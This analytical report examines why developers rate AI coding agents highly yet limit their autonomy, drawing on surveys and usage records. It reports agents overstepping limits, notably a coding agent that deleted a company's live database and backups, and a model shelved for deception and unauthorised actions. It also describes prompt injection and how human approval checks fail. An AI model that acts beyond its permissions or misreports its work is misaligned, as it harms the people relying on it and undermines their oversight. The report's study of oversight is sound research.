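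Similarly, 59% agreed that AI-written code creates major liabilities, so at least 47% hold this view and also believe that AI makes them much more productive. These minimums are approximate because the number of respondents varied by question, and productivity is an imperfect proxy for capability. But most of this group clearly value agents highly while withholding autonomy from them, a pattern for which the public polls gave only suggestive evidence.

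The 25% is probably higher than it would be among developers in general. Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026) describes its respondents as "a fairly AI-native group". Founders and chief technology officers make up 23% of the sample, and about 68% of respondents work in organisations with fewer than 100 people. A founder of a five-person company can give an agent full autonomy without asking anyone, and the agent's mistakes would affect fewer customers than they would at a bank.

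It is also much higher than the 6.6% of Stack Overflow's respondents who trust AI for important work decisions, partly because the samples differ and partly because the surveys asked about different things. An engineer who lets an agent edit files in a test project without approval, but would never let it decide anything important, would count as granting full autonomy in one survey and as trusting AI only for low-risk tasks in the other.

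Many of the engineers expect agents to get more freedom. 56% agreed that within the next five years agents will buy things without approval, and 27% disagreed. Some of those who agreed may not want this to happen.

All three sponsors stand to gain from these results. Notion and Vercel sell products for building or using AI agents, and Amplify Partners invests in technology start-ups. A company that reads that 90% of its peers let agents make changes may feel it is falling behind. The finding that most agents still need a human's approval is less obviously helpful to the sponsors, which makes it somewhat more credible.

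### Companies' plans in the summer of 2026

One survey seems to show that companies suddenly became less willing to let agents act alone. VentureBeat, a technology news site, asks its readers and panel members whether their organisations let agents change production systems based on automated tests, with no human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among organisations with autonomous agents, the share that already allowed this or were building towards it fell from 75% in July to 56% in August.

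The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of whom worked for organisations that deploy autonomous agents. If July's group was about the same size and both were random samples, the margin of error on the difference would be about 12 percentage points, or about 15 if July's group had only 50 people. The 19-point fall is larger than either margin, so it is too large to be explained by ordinary sampling variation.

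But these were not random samples, and different people answered each time. VentureBeat notes that final decision-makers on AI purchases made up 53% of respondents in August, compared with 44% in July. This difference can't explain the fall. In both months, final decision-makers were more willing than other respondents to do without human review, so their larger share should have raised the August figure slightly. Among final decision-makers alone, the share willing to do without human review fell from 88% to 61%.

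Another result suggests the two groups differed in ways VentureBeat didn't measure. The share using OpenAI's tools for evaluating AI systems rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. VentureBeat treats the rise as real and contrasts it with the growing caution about autonomy. Large companies rarely adopt new tools that quickly, so a more likely explanation is that the August survey reached more of OpenAI's customers. If the mix of companies changed that much, it could also explain some or all of the fall from 75% to 56%.

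VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that in an earlier survey of 157 enterprises, two-thirds allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards them. It is unclear whether that share covers all 157 or only those that deploy agents. If it covers only those that deploy agents, July was unusually high, and the 11-point difference between the earlier survey and August could be chance. If it covers all 157, the matching figure for August is 47%, and the fall from the earlier survey to August was about as large as the fall from July to August.

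The word "trusting" in Plumb's headline also covers a wide range of companies. In August, 32% of companies with agents already let them change production systems without review, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were still building towards this and could easily drop those plans. A further 42% expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July. VentureBeat calls that increase statistically significant, but the test can't show whether companies changed their minds or different companies answered. As a news site, VentureBeat also has some reason to emphasise a sudden retreat, because it makes a better headline than a steady figure.

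The respondents had good reason to doubt their automated tests. Among those whose organisations test AI systems before release, 61% said at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers in the past year. In the earlier survey, only one in 20 enterprises fully trusted automated evaluation. A company may therefore think its agent is very capable but have no reliable way to find out whether it is ready to work alone.

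## Why technical people may rate AI highly and refuse it autonomy

At least 59% of respondents to the 2026 AI Engineering Survey use agents and feel much more productive with AI, but don't let agents make changes without approval. There are at least seven possible explanations for this combination, and several could be true of the same person. None of the surveys described so far asked developers to choose between them, so the evidence is uneven:

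| Explanation | Evidence that it makes developers withhold autonomy |
|---|---|
| They have seen more failures | Indirect. Many report output that is almost right, but frequent users trust AI more |
| They can check the work | Fairly direct. Nearly half say their trust depends on easy checking |
| They answer for the result | Plausible only |
| Hostile text can steer an agent | The danger is real, but its effect on permissions is unknown |
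| They doubt the agent's conduct | Direct for one AI company, indirect for developers |
| They fear for their jobs or craft | Plausible only, and the way they use AI points the other way |
| Cautious people answer more surveys | Unmeasured, and unlikely to explain the whole pattern |

### Seeing more failures

Developers see many AI failures because they see a lot of AI output. This alone shouldn't make them more cautious, because reliability depends on the share of outputs that fail, not the number. A developer who has watched an agent make 1,000 changes and get 20 wrong has seen more failures than a manager who has watched it make ten and get one wrong. But the developer has reason to think the agent is about 98% reliable, and the manager only about 90%.

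The explanation works better if developers *recognise* more failures. Suppose an agent gets 10 of 100 changes wrong, and 8 of those 10 are almost right. A manager who clicks around the shop's website may notice only the two obvious failures, while a developer who reads the code may notice all ten. She would then have a lower opinion of the agent than he does, which explains her caution but not why she would rate it highly. Almost-right output can lead to both attitudes only if she learns something from it besides the error rate. She may be impressed that the agent gets 90% of changes right but also have learned that most of its errors don't look like errors, so people are unlikely to catch them by accident.

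People who use AI more seem to trust it more. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* reports that 49% of developers who used AI daily trusted it in 2025, compared with 30% of those who used it weekly. If exposure to failures were the main cause of distrust, we would expect the opposite. These figures don't prove that use builds trust, though, because people who trust AI presumably choose to use it more.

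According to Stack Overflow, experienced developers typically distrust AI most, but they also use it least. In its February survey of almost 900 users, designed with OpenAI, 56% of experienced developers used AI at work every day, compared with 68% of early-career developers. The experienced developers' distrust is therefore unlikely to come from having seen more AI output. They may be better at spotting errors, or more confident that they would do the job better themselves.

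A fair test would give novices and experts the same outputs, some with hidden defects, and ask both groups how good the agent is and what they would let it do. If the experts found more defects but granted as much autonomy as the novices did, the failures they had seen would not explain their reluctance.

### Being able to check the work

A person who can check an agent's work cheaply has more reason to insist on checking it. Suppose a wrong change would cost a shop $5,000 and a review catches 80% of errors. A developer can review a change in $20 worth of her own time, so she should let the agent act alone only if it is more than 99.5% reliable. The shop's owner can't read code and would have to pay a contractor $200, so his threshold is 95%. Even if both think the agent is 98% reliable, she should review its changes and he should let it act alone.

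Developers' own answers support this explanation. In Stack Overflow's 2026 annual survey, developers most often said they trust AI's output when they can easily verify it. They also check what they learn from AI. In Stack Overflow's February survey, only 1% used AI alone to learn, while 58% combined it with technical documentation. *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) reports that agents are among developers' top tools for writing and testing code, but that manual checks still determine what reaches production.

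These answers are about whether people trust AI, though, not whether they would let it act on its own. When an agent's work is easy to check, people are more willing to use it but less willing to let the agent skip the check. A survey that counts using the work as trust and requiring the check as distrust could put the same developer in both groups.

Quick checking also can't explain why many developers keep AI away from some tasks altogether, such as deployment and monitoring. A developer can read code at leisure before using it, but she may have only minutes to judge a command during an outage. If developers withheld autonomy only because checking is quick, they should be *more* willing to hand over work that is slow to check. They also complain that debugging AI-generated code takes extra time, which gives reason to doubt that checking is so quick.

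### Answering for the result

If an agent breaks the shop's website, the owner will ask the developer what happened. A developer who expects to be blamed has reason to limit the agent's autonomy, particularly if she gets little credit for the time an unsupervised agent would save. But she may still be less strict than the owner would like if a mistake would hurt her much less than him. Blame therefore explains developers' caution only if they expect a lot of it to fall on them personally, which the surveys didn't measure.

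VentureBeat found that final decision-makers were more willing than other respondents to let agents change live systems without human review. This could be because people below them take the blame for the agents' mistakes, or because decision-makers rarely see those mistakes.

Developers are also cautious when they have no employer to answer to. In the February survey, Stack Overflow asked whether they would want an AI agent to represent them on a job platform. Only 17% said "absolutely" and another 24% would accept under certain conditions, while 46% would prefer not to or definitely would not. The feature most likely to interest them in such a platform was the option for a human to intervene at every step. An agent that applied for the wrong job would embarrass only the developer, so responsibility to an employer can't be the only reason for wanting control, although careers matter enough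 to make people careful anyway.

An experiment could separate responsibility from the other explanations by telling half of a group of developers that their company will take the blame for any error the agent makes. If both halves give the agent the same permissions, fear of blame does not explain their caution.

### Hostile text

An AI agent receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it may treat the material as instructions. In an attack called prompt injection, someone exploits this by hiding a command in an email, web page or code comment. A developer who knows about this risk has a reason to restrict even an agent that never makes ordinary mistakes, because it could skilfully carry out the attacker's command.

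A developer who worries about attacks hidden in the text an agent reads will probably give more freedom to an agent that reads only her own files than to an equally skilled one that reads customers' emails. She will probably also care more about limiting what the agent can access than about approving each step, since a well-disguised attack may fool her too.

The AI Engineering Survey found that developers limit what agents can reach. But these precautions also protect against honest mistakes, so we can't tell from them which danger the developers had in mind. Stack Overflow's pulse survey found concern about agents' security, but that could refer to prompt injection, leaked data or insecure code.

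Models are becoming harder to steer in this way. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the model OpenAI released in September 2026, reports that the model resists prompt injection better than its predecessor and takes fewer destructive actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports that it resists jailbreaks better, in which users try to talk a model out of its safety rules.

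If developers worried mainly about hostile text, they should relax their permissions as these results improve. But they might reasonably hesitate, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. The commentary itself expresses doubt that scores on everyday tasks can support broad claims about a model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what its developers and users intend.

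### Doubts about conduct

A developer may believe an agent can do a job and still doubt whether it will stick to the job and report honestly what it did. In Mayer and colleagues' scheme, these are doubts about integrity, not ability. Events in 2026 gave people good reason for both doubts.

In April, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that its login details didn't match. According to AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, instead of stopping to ask for help. The volume also held the live data and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused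 a 30-hour crisis for the company and its customers.

It is unclear whether this was a failure of ability or of conduct. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting its task. If that is right, a more able model should be less likely to repeat the mistake. The AI Incident Database account emphasizes the agent's failure to stop and ask more heavily. A more able model that also tended not to ask might find a way to delete data sooner.

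PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (written as lifeof_jer) that the agent wrote a confession listing the safety rules it had violated. The confession is weak evidence about why the agent acted, because a language model asked to explain itself will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about the details for this reason, and adds that the data was eventually recovered.

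Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports his criticisms of Railway, which let a single command erase a volume without confirmation, kept the backups on the same volume as the live data, and issued access keys with very broad permissions. A required confirmation could have prevented the loss whether the agent was confused or reckless. So a developer can conclude that the agent needed less access without deciding what was wrong with it.

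OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is clearer evidence that technical people withhold autonomy because of an AI's conduct. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its permissions and the other whether it reported its actions accurately.

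OpenAI shelved the model in September, a few weeks before its planned release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the request without checking back. A company deciding what to sell to millions of customers has more to lose than a developer deciding what to run on her laptop, and it has to consider lawyers and regulators. Still, OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model, and it wasn't worried that the model lacked skill.

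An agent's work is much harder to review when its report is inaccurate, even if the report only leaves something out. Suppose a developer asks an agent to test a database change against last month's orders, but the file of orders is missing. She can supply the file in a minute if the agent tells her. But if the agent tests the change on a few invented orders and reports that everything passed, she has to repeat its work to discover the problem, so its report helps her only if she can rely on it to mention problems.

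### Why more capability can mean less trust

When an agent might overstep its task, greater skill can make it more dangerous to leave unsupervised. Suppose two agents each overstep once in 1,000 jobs. The weaker one makes ordinary errors in 2% of jobs and the stronger one in 0.5%, at $500 per error. When the weaker agent oversteps, it usually fails to do anything serious, and the damage averages $1,000. The stronger one can find and use a forgotten access key, and the damage when it oversteps averages $50,000.

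| Average cost per job | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | $10.00 | $2.50 |
| Overstepping | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| Total | $11.00 | $52.50 |

The stronger agent does its assigned work four times as reliably as the weaker one and is no more likely to overstep, but leaving it unsupervised leads to almost five times the losses. To match the weaker agent's total losses, it would have to overstep only about once in 5,900 jobs. A developer who sees an agent's skill improve quickly but has no evidence about its conduct could therefore reasonably trust it less than before. A stronger agent may also be better at hiding what it did, which would make the comparison even less favorable to it.

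OpenAI's *Path to Astra* makes a similar argument about cybersecurity. A model that is good at breaking into computers could cause harm without a malicious user if it took unauthorised actions, both inside the company and after release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company then paused some of its training for two weeks. When it paused more work in August, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

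More capable models don't always behave worse. An agent that understood Railway's storage better might have realised that the volume held live data, and GPT-6 Astra was both more skilled and less likely to take destructive actions. The argument shows only that evidence about a model's conduct is still needed when its ability improves.

Some evidence suggests that people weigh AI's ability and benevolence separately. *More Capable, Less Benevolent* (Novozhilova, Mays and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,506 people about AI in education, health care and the creative arts, and found that they rated its abilities above its benevolence. *Understanding affective trust in AI*, a dissertation, measured how comfortable people felt with various AI applications. In 21 of 24 tests, people who thought an application was more benevolent were more comfortable with it, even after accounting for their familiarity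 with it and their reasoned trust in it.

Neither study focused on developers, and benevolence is not the same as keeping to a task. The surveys of developers covered accuracy and security but not whether agents overstep or leave things out of their reports. If developers gave an agent with poor conduct results as much freedom as an equally skilled one with good results, that would count strongly against this explanation.

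### Jobs and craft

Developers might also want to limit agents' autonomy because they fear for their jobs or enjoy doing the work themselves. *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* (Cawley, 2026) reports growing distrust among developers about how AI may affect their jobs. But a developer who fears losing her job can still set permissions purely on technical grounds.

This fear does not seem to determine which tasks developers hand over to AI. If it did, they would protect the work they value most and be reluctant to hand over even harmless tasks. Writing code is probably the part of the work that most programmers think of as their craft, yet it is one of the tasks they hand over most readily. They are much less willing to hand over deployment and monitoring, which few people take up programming to do. Some programmers also refused to take part in METR's second trial because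 they disliked working without AI.

If agents write most of the code, approving it may be the last part of a developer's job that seems to need a person, and she might refuse to hand it over for fear of losing her salary. Researchers could test this by comparing employees with founders, who gain directly when an agent replaces paid work. Founders probably do give agents more freedom, but they also have no boss who might object, so the comparison would have to adjust for that.

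### Who answers the surveys

Developers may be less cautious than the surveys suggest if cautious people are more likely to answer them. This could plausibly happen with Stack Overflow's survey, which recruits mainly through the company's own website. Developers who now take all their questions to a chatbot may never see the invitation, and those who still visit the site may trust AI less.

The AI Engineering Survey probably has the opposite bias, because it attracted people who build AI products and use agents heavily. Even so, 75% of respondents with agents either gave them read-only access or kept a person involved in changes. If the true share among such engineers were 50%, those who restrict their agents would have to be three times as likely to answer the survey as those who don't. That is possible but seems unlikely, given how enthusiastic the respondents otherwise were.

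Selection in who answers surveys could also make this pattern look more or less common than it is. Some engineers do fit it, since they said in the same survey that they value agents highly and that they restrict them. Records of what people permit agents to do would help settle how common this is, because they include people who never answer surveys.

### Are technical people more reluctant than everyone else?

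The best direct comparison suggests that AI experts are much less reluctant than the public to trust AI with decisions, whereas all seven explanations assume that technical people are unusually reluctant. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts who had written for or presented at AI conferences. It asked both groups whether AI would ever reach a point where they would trust it to make important decisions for them. About half of the experts thought it would, compared with 13% of the public, while 63% of the public thought it never would.

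| | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Would one day trust AI with important decisions | About half | 13% |
| Think today's AI would drive people better than professional drivers | 51% | 19% |
| Are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| Are extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 25% | 56% |
| Have little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
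| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |

The experts rated AI's ability more highly than the public did and were more willing to trust it with decisions, as one would expect if perceived capability raises trust. But they were just as likely to want more control over AI, and they had almost as little confidence in AI companies. Many experts evidently think highly of the technology but are dissatisfied with how others use it.

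The large number of men in AI accounts for only part of the difference between experts and the public. Among experts, 58% of men and 30% of women thought they would one day trust AI with important decisions. If half of the experts had been women, the overall figure would have been about 44%, still more than three times the public's.

Where experts work may also affect their trust. Pew Research Center found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Working for a company may make experts more confident in companies, or experts who are already confident may be more likely to take the job.

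The comparison has important limits. The experts' answers represent only those who responded, and many experts have careers that depend on AI doing well. The question was about what AI might *ever* become, so an expert could answer yes and still refuse to give today's agents access to a database. The surveys also date from August to October 2024, before most people had used an agent. There may be no newer equivalent, since Stanford's 2026 AI Index still relied on these surveys, according to *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026).

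A German study found a similar gap. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. Each person rated 15 of 71 short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or considering humans a threat, for likelihood, risk, benefit and desirability. The experts generally thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did.

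The two groups also weighed risk differently. Petrova (2026) explains in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that expected benefits influenced the experts' overall judgments about three times as strongly as risks did, while risks mattered much more to the public. The public was also more likely to see AI that makes independent decisions, for example in politics or war, as a severe threat. If technical knowledge made people dwell on what could go wrong, the experts should have been more concerned about risk than the public.

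This study is less useful for judging individual scenarios, because only about 25 experts rated each one. It also took place in early 2023, and its scenarios described what might happen to society, not what participants would permit. A researcher who thinks AI will be good for medicine may still want a doctor to check her own scan. Brauner and colleagues also describe a study in which Jensen and colleagues interviewed 20 AI experts and 25 members of the American public. Interviewees widely supported human oversight where the stakes were high.

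Research on familiarity with AI is mostly consistent with these comparisons. Brauner and colleagues cite a study by Novozhilova and colleagues in which people who were more familiar with AI and more competent with technology trusted AI more. They also cite an exception, a study by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. But wider exposure hasn't made whole populations more accepting. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared two waves of a representative Swiss survey and found that acceptance had fallen.

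Software developers might be more careful than AI researchers because they were judging what an agent may do to a system they maintain, while researchers were mostly judging what AI will do for the world. No survey described here asked both groups the same question about permission, so developers' caution could come from their circumstances instead of their knowledge. An AI researcher who had to keep a shop's website running might set the same limits.

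Unlike developers, technology enthusiasts may use every new model without being able to read its code or having to answer to anyone for the result. If developers are careful because they can easily check an agent's work and are responsible for it, enthusiasts who think just as highly of the agent should give it more freedom. Surveys rarely identify enthusiasts as a group, and a positive attitude to AI is a poor substitute, since Wheeler and colleagues found that it predicted little once they accounted for trust.

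## What users permit in practice

Survey respondents have to imagine what they would let an agent do, or remember what they have let it do. Wheeler and colleagues warn that preferences about hypothetical agents may change once people experience real errors and benefits. Companies that sell agents have records of what their customers actually permit. These permissions can be evidence of *revealed trust*, meaning trust inferred from behaviour rather than stated in surveys, but people can also permit a lot for other reasons.

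### What Anthropic's records show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code and from Anthropic's API, through which other companies build its models into their own products. The Claude Code records cover whole sessions, so the researchers could see how long the agent worked, whether it needed approval and when the user stopped it. The API records cover a wider range of work, but only one action at a time.

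The researchers measured how long Claude Code works unattended by the length of a turn, which runs from the user's instruction until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and the new users had less ambitious projects. Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model can do the same work in less time.

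These turn lengths cover all users together, but Anthropic also compared newer and more experienced users on two other measures:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

How often users interrupt an agent depends partly on how they supervise it, which may explain why experienced users seem both more and less trusting than new ones. Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up her shop's website, and the eighth of its 20 commands would change the wrong file. If she approves each command, she can refuse the eighth when the agent asks. If she has turned on automatic approval, she has to notice the mistake and press stop. She objects to the same command either way, but only pressing stop counts as an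 interruption.

Anthropic similarly explains the pattern as a shift from checking each step to monitoring the whole task and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is reasonable, although experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. An interruption also doesn't always show vigilance. In a sample covering all users, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, while 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting, and the records can't show whether they were watching those turns.

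On Anthropic's API, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. A person can easily approve one edit, but not each of the thousands of steps in writing a large program. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of all actions were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Much of this autonomy covers work that someone can undo, which fits with what cautious people say in surveys. An AI model classified the actions and sometimes mislabeled them as having human involvement, so the true involvement is probably lower.

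### Later records

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) provides the best independent check on Anthropic's figures. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted about 4.5% of turns, and one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than 55 minutes. Both figures are similar to Anthropic's. But users also pushed back after about 46% of their turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Counting only interruptions would miss about nine-tenths of users' objections.

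Users objected about as often in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code they kept as in other sessions. The share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months, so these developers handed over much more of the coding without becoming passive. Their objections didn't catch every problem. An automated scanner found almost four times as many new security weaknesses per line in these sessions as in those where people wrote all the code, though this may partly reflect differences between the projects.

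OpenAI's records measure how much work people hand over, but not how closely they check it. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of users gave Codex, the company's coding agent, a task that would take a person over an hour. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual users who had given Codex a task that would take a person more than eight hours had grown almost tenfold since the start of the year.

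OpenAI's staff are much more likely than other Codex users to run agents in parallel. In one week in June, about two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once, compared with 11% of OpenAI staff. The median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours a day. The top 1% had at least 71 hours of agent work a day, added up across several agents running at once.

### What a near-automatic yes is worth

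Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The approval rate alone can't show that users are approving requests without checking them. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected only to danger would approve 99.9% of them. Out of 10,000 requests, users would reject 300, of which at most ten could be dangerous, so most rejections would have to be for other reasons, such as the agent taking the wrong approach.

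To measure attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests, a decline consistent with automation complacency.

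The value of asking for approval depends heavily on these rates. Suppose one command in 1,000 would do $5,000 of damage, and each request costs a developer 50 cents in time and lost concentration. If she catches 80% of dangerous commands, each review saves $4 on average. If she catches 13.6%, it saves 68 cents, which barely covers the cost. If she catches 5%, it saves 25 cents, and she would be better off not being asked.

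The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work, because they knew it was a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, because it was about to switch many customers to auto mode, in which an AI system checks each command instead of a person. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so combining their checks with auto mode would have raised the total to just 943. But the comparison covers only dangerous commands, and a checker that also blocked many harmless ones would be much less useful.

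Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. However, developers may reserve manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make it look less safe than it is. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

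Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but only 3% of individual requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A user who approves every command may therefore still have made most of the decisions that matter to her.

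### Asking to be asked

Many developers believe they check permission requests more carefully than Anthropic's testers did. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. If the same share of Anthropic's testers had read carefully and always caught the danger, the testers would have refused about half of the dangerous commands, but they refused only 13.6%.

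Of the practitioners, 62% also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never give it full administrative control of a computer. Yet a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. These findings may be compatible, because 82% of the practitioners were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, and some of those sessions presumably ran in one. The quarter is also a share of sessions, not people, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. For the same reason, it doesn't contradict the surveys in which most developers say they rarely use autopilot.

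The gap between what people say they want and what they permit is clearer when a study measures both in the same people. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and files. One group first set a rule of "always allow", "always ask" or "never allow" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "always ask" for 114 of 140 rules. During the day, the agent attempted seven things that nobody had requested, and about 60% of these attempts (148) went through. In 133 of those 148 cases, the participant had been asked and said yes.

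This group also stopped unrequested actions less often, by about 20 percentage points, than people who had set no rules and approved every action individually. Choosing "ask" postpones the decision until the person is busy and the agent has a specific proposal. Some participants may have liked what the agent proposed, and no real money or files were at risk. Still, a survey of their rules alone would have made them look much more cautious than they were.

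People can also permit less than their trust would suggest. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants rated their trust in an AI and chose whether to reject its help, verify its work or delegate fully. They delegated fully in 45 of the 217 trials where trust was high (21%), compared with 3 of the other 175 (2%). Even when trust was high, they usually rejected the AI's help or verified its work.

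### What students regretted delegating

A permission can look like trust in the records even when the person regrets it. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied computer science students at Virginia Tech. In a screening survey of 64, 42% were comfortable sharing control with an automated system, 33% preferred mostly manual control, and only 6% preferred to delegate fully. The researchers then watched 20 students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students gave ratings from 1 to 5:

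| Task | Trust | Supervision needed | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.05 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 2.60 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.10 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 3.80 | 2.35 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected to OpenClaw sending the email without showing it to them first, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this *delegation regret*, meaning that the person accepts the quality of the work but wishes the agent had not acted without authorisation. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email, but still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". Eight students were also surprised that the agent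 had saved a schedule as a file without telling them.

Usage records would probably show the email as a success, because the student asked for it, the agent sent it, and nobody interrupted. Students thought the tasks needed similar amounts of supervision, with differences small enough to be due to chance. They therefore seem to have wanted one checkpoint before the email went out rather than closer monitoring throughout.

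Pochampally and colleagues argue that irreversible actions visible to others reduce trust more than high stakes do. Their evidence is that students were relaxed about the submission check, the task with the highest stakes. But the agent only recommended a file, which the student could still check before submitting, so the comparison is between acting and advising. Students also rated the email as the least successful of the five tasks, so doubts about ability may explain part of the drop in trust. All the students did the tasks in the same order, and this version of OpenClaw offered no preview, though another agent might. It is harder to attribute the wish for approval to these factors, because it was much stronger for the email than for any other task.

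### How autonomy can rise without trust

Default settings affect how much autonomy people grant. When Anthropic collected its early figures, Claude Code asked for approval unless the user changed the setting, so some new users may have approved each action only because they hadn't found the alternative. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. If unattended work increased that month, the reason may be only that people rarely change their settings.

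Employers can also choose for their staff. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, so the records would overstate their trust. Another company could switch auto mode off for programmers who would happily use it, and the records would then understate theirs.

Deadlines and fatigue push people towards approving an agent's requests. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours left to deliver, "I'm not going to read anything". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. If an agent learned from such approvals to stop asking, it would be relying on decisions its user made while paying little attention.

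People can also permit more than they realise. By June, about half of active Claude Code users on the command line had written rules that let some commands run without a permission request. Many of these rules cover tools such as Python. A developer may write one so that the agent can run her tests, but the rule also permits almost anything else a Python program can do, such as deleting files or sending data elsewhere.

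Usage records cover only people who chose the product, and figures for experienced users cover only those who kept using it. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 quit and everyone else stays, the share who approve automatically rises from 20% to 40%, even though nobody has changed their habits. Anthropic found a rise of about that size. Some of its users surely did change their habits, but the published percentages don't show how many.

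### Capability or familiarity?

Autonomy might be rising because agents are getting better or because people are getting used to them. Anthropic thinks familiarity is part of the explanation, since the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping whenever it released a new model. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which blurs sudden jumps, and people who revise their opinions slowly would take weeks to give a better model more freedom. Familiarity and capability also rise together, since someone in her 750th session is probably using a newer model than in her first.

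Differences between people who use the same models are better evidence. Johnston and colleagues argue that if capability alone determined adoption, OpenAI's staff and its customers would use Codex in similar ways. They use it differently, and familiarity may be one reason, but the staff also have unlimited use and an employer that encourages them to use it.

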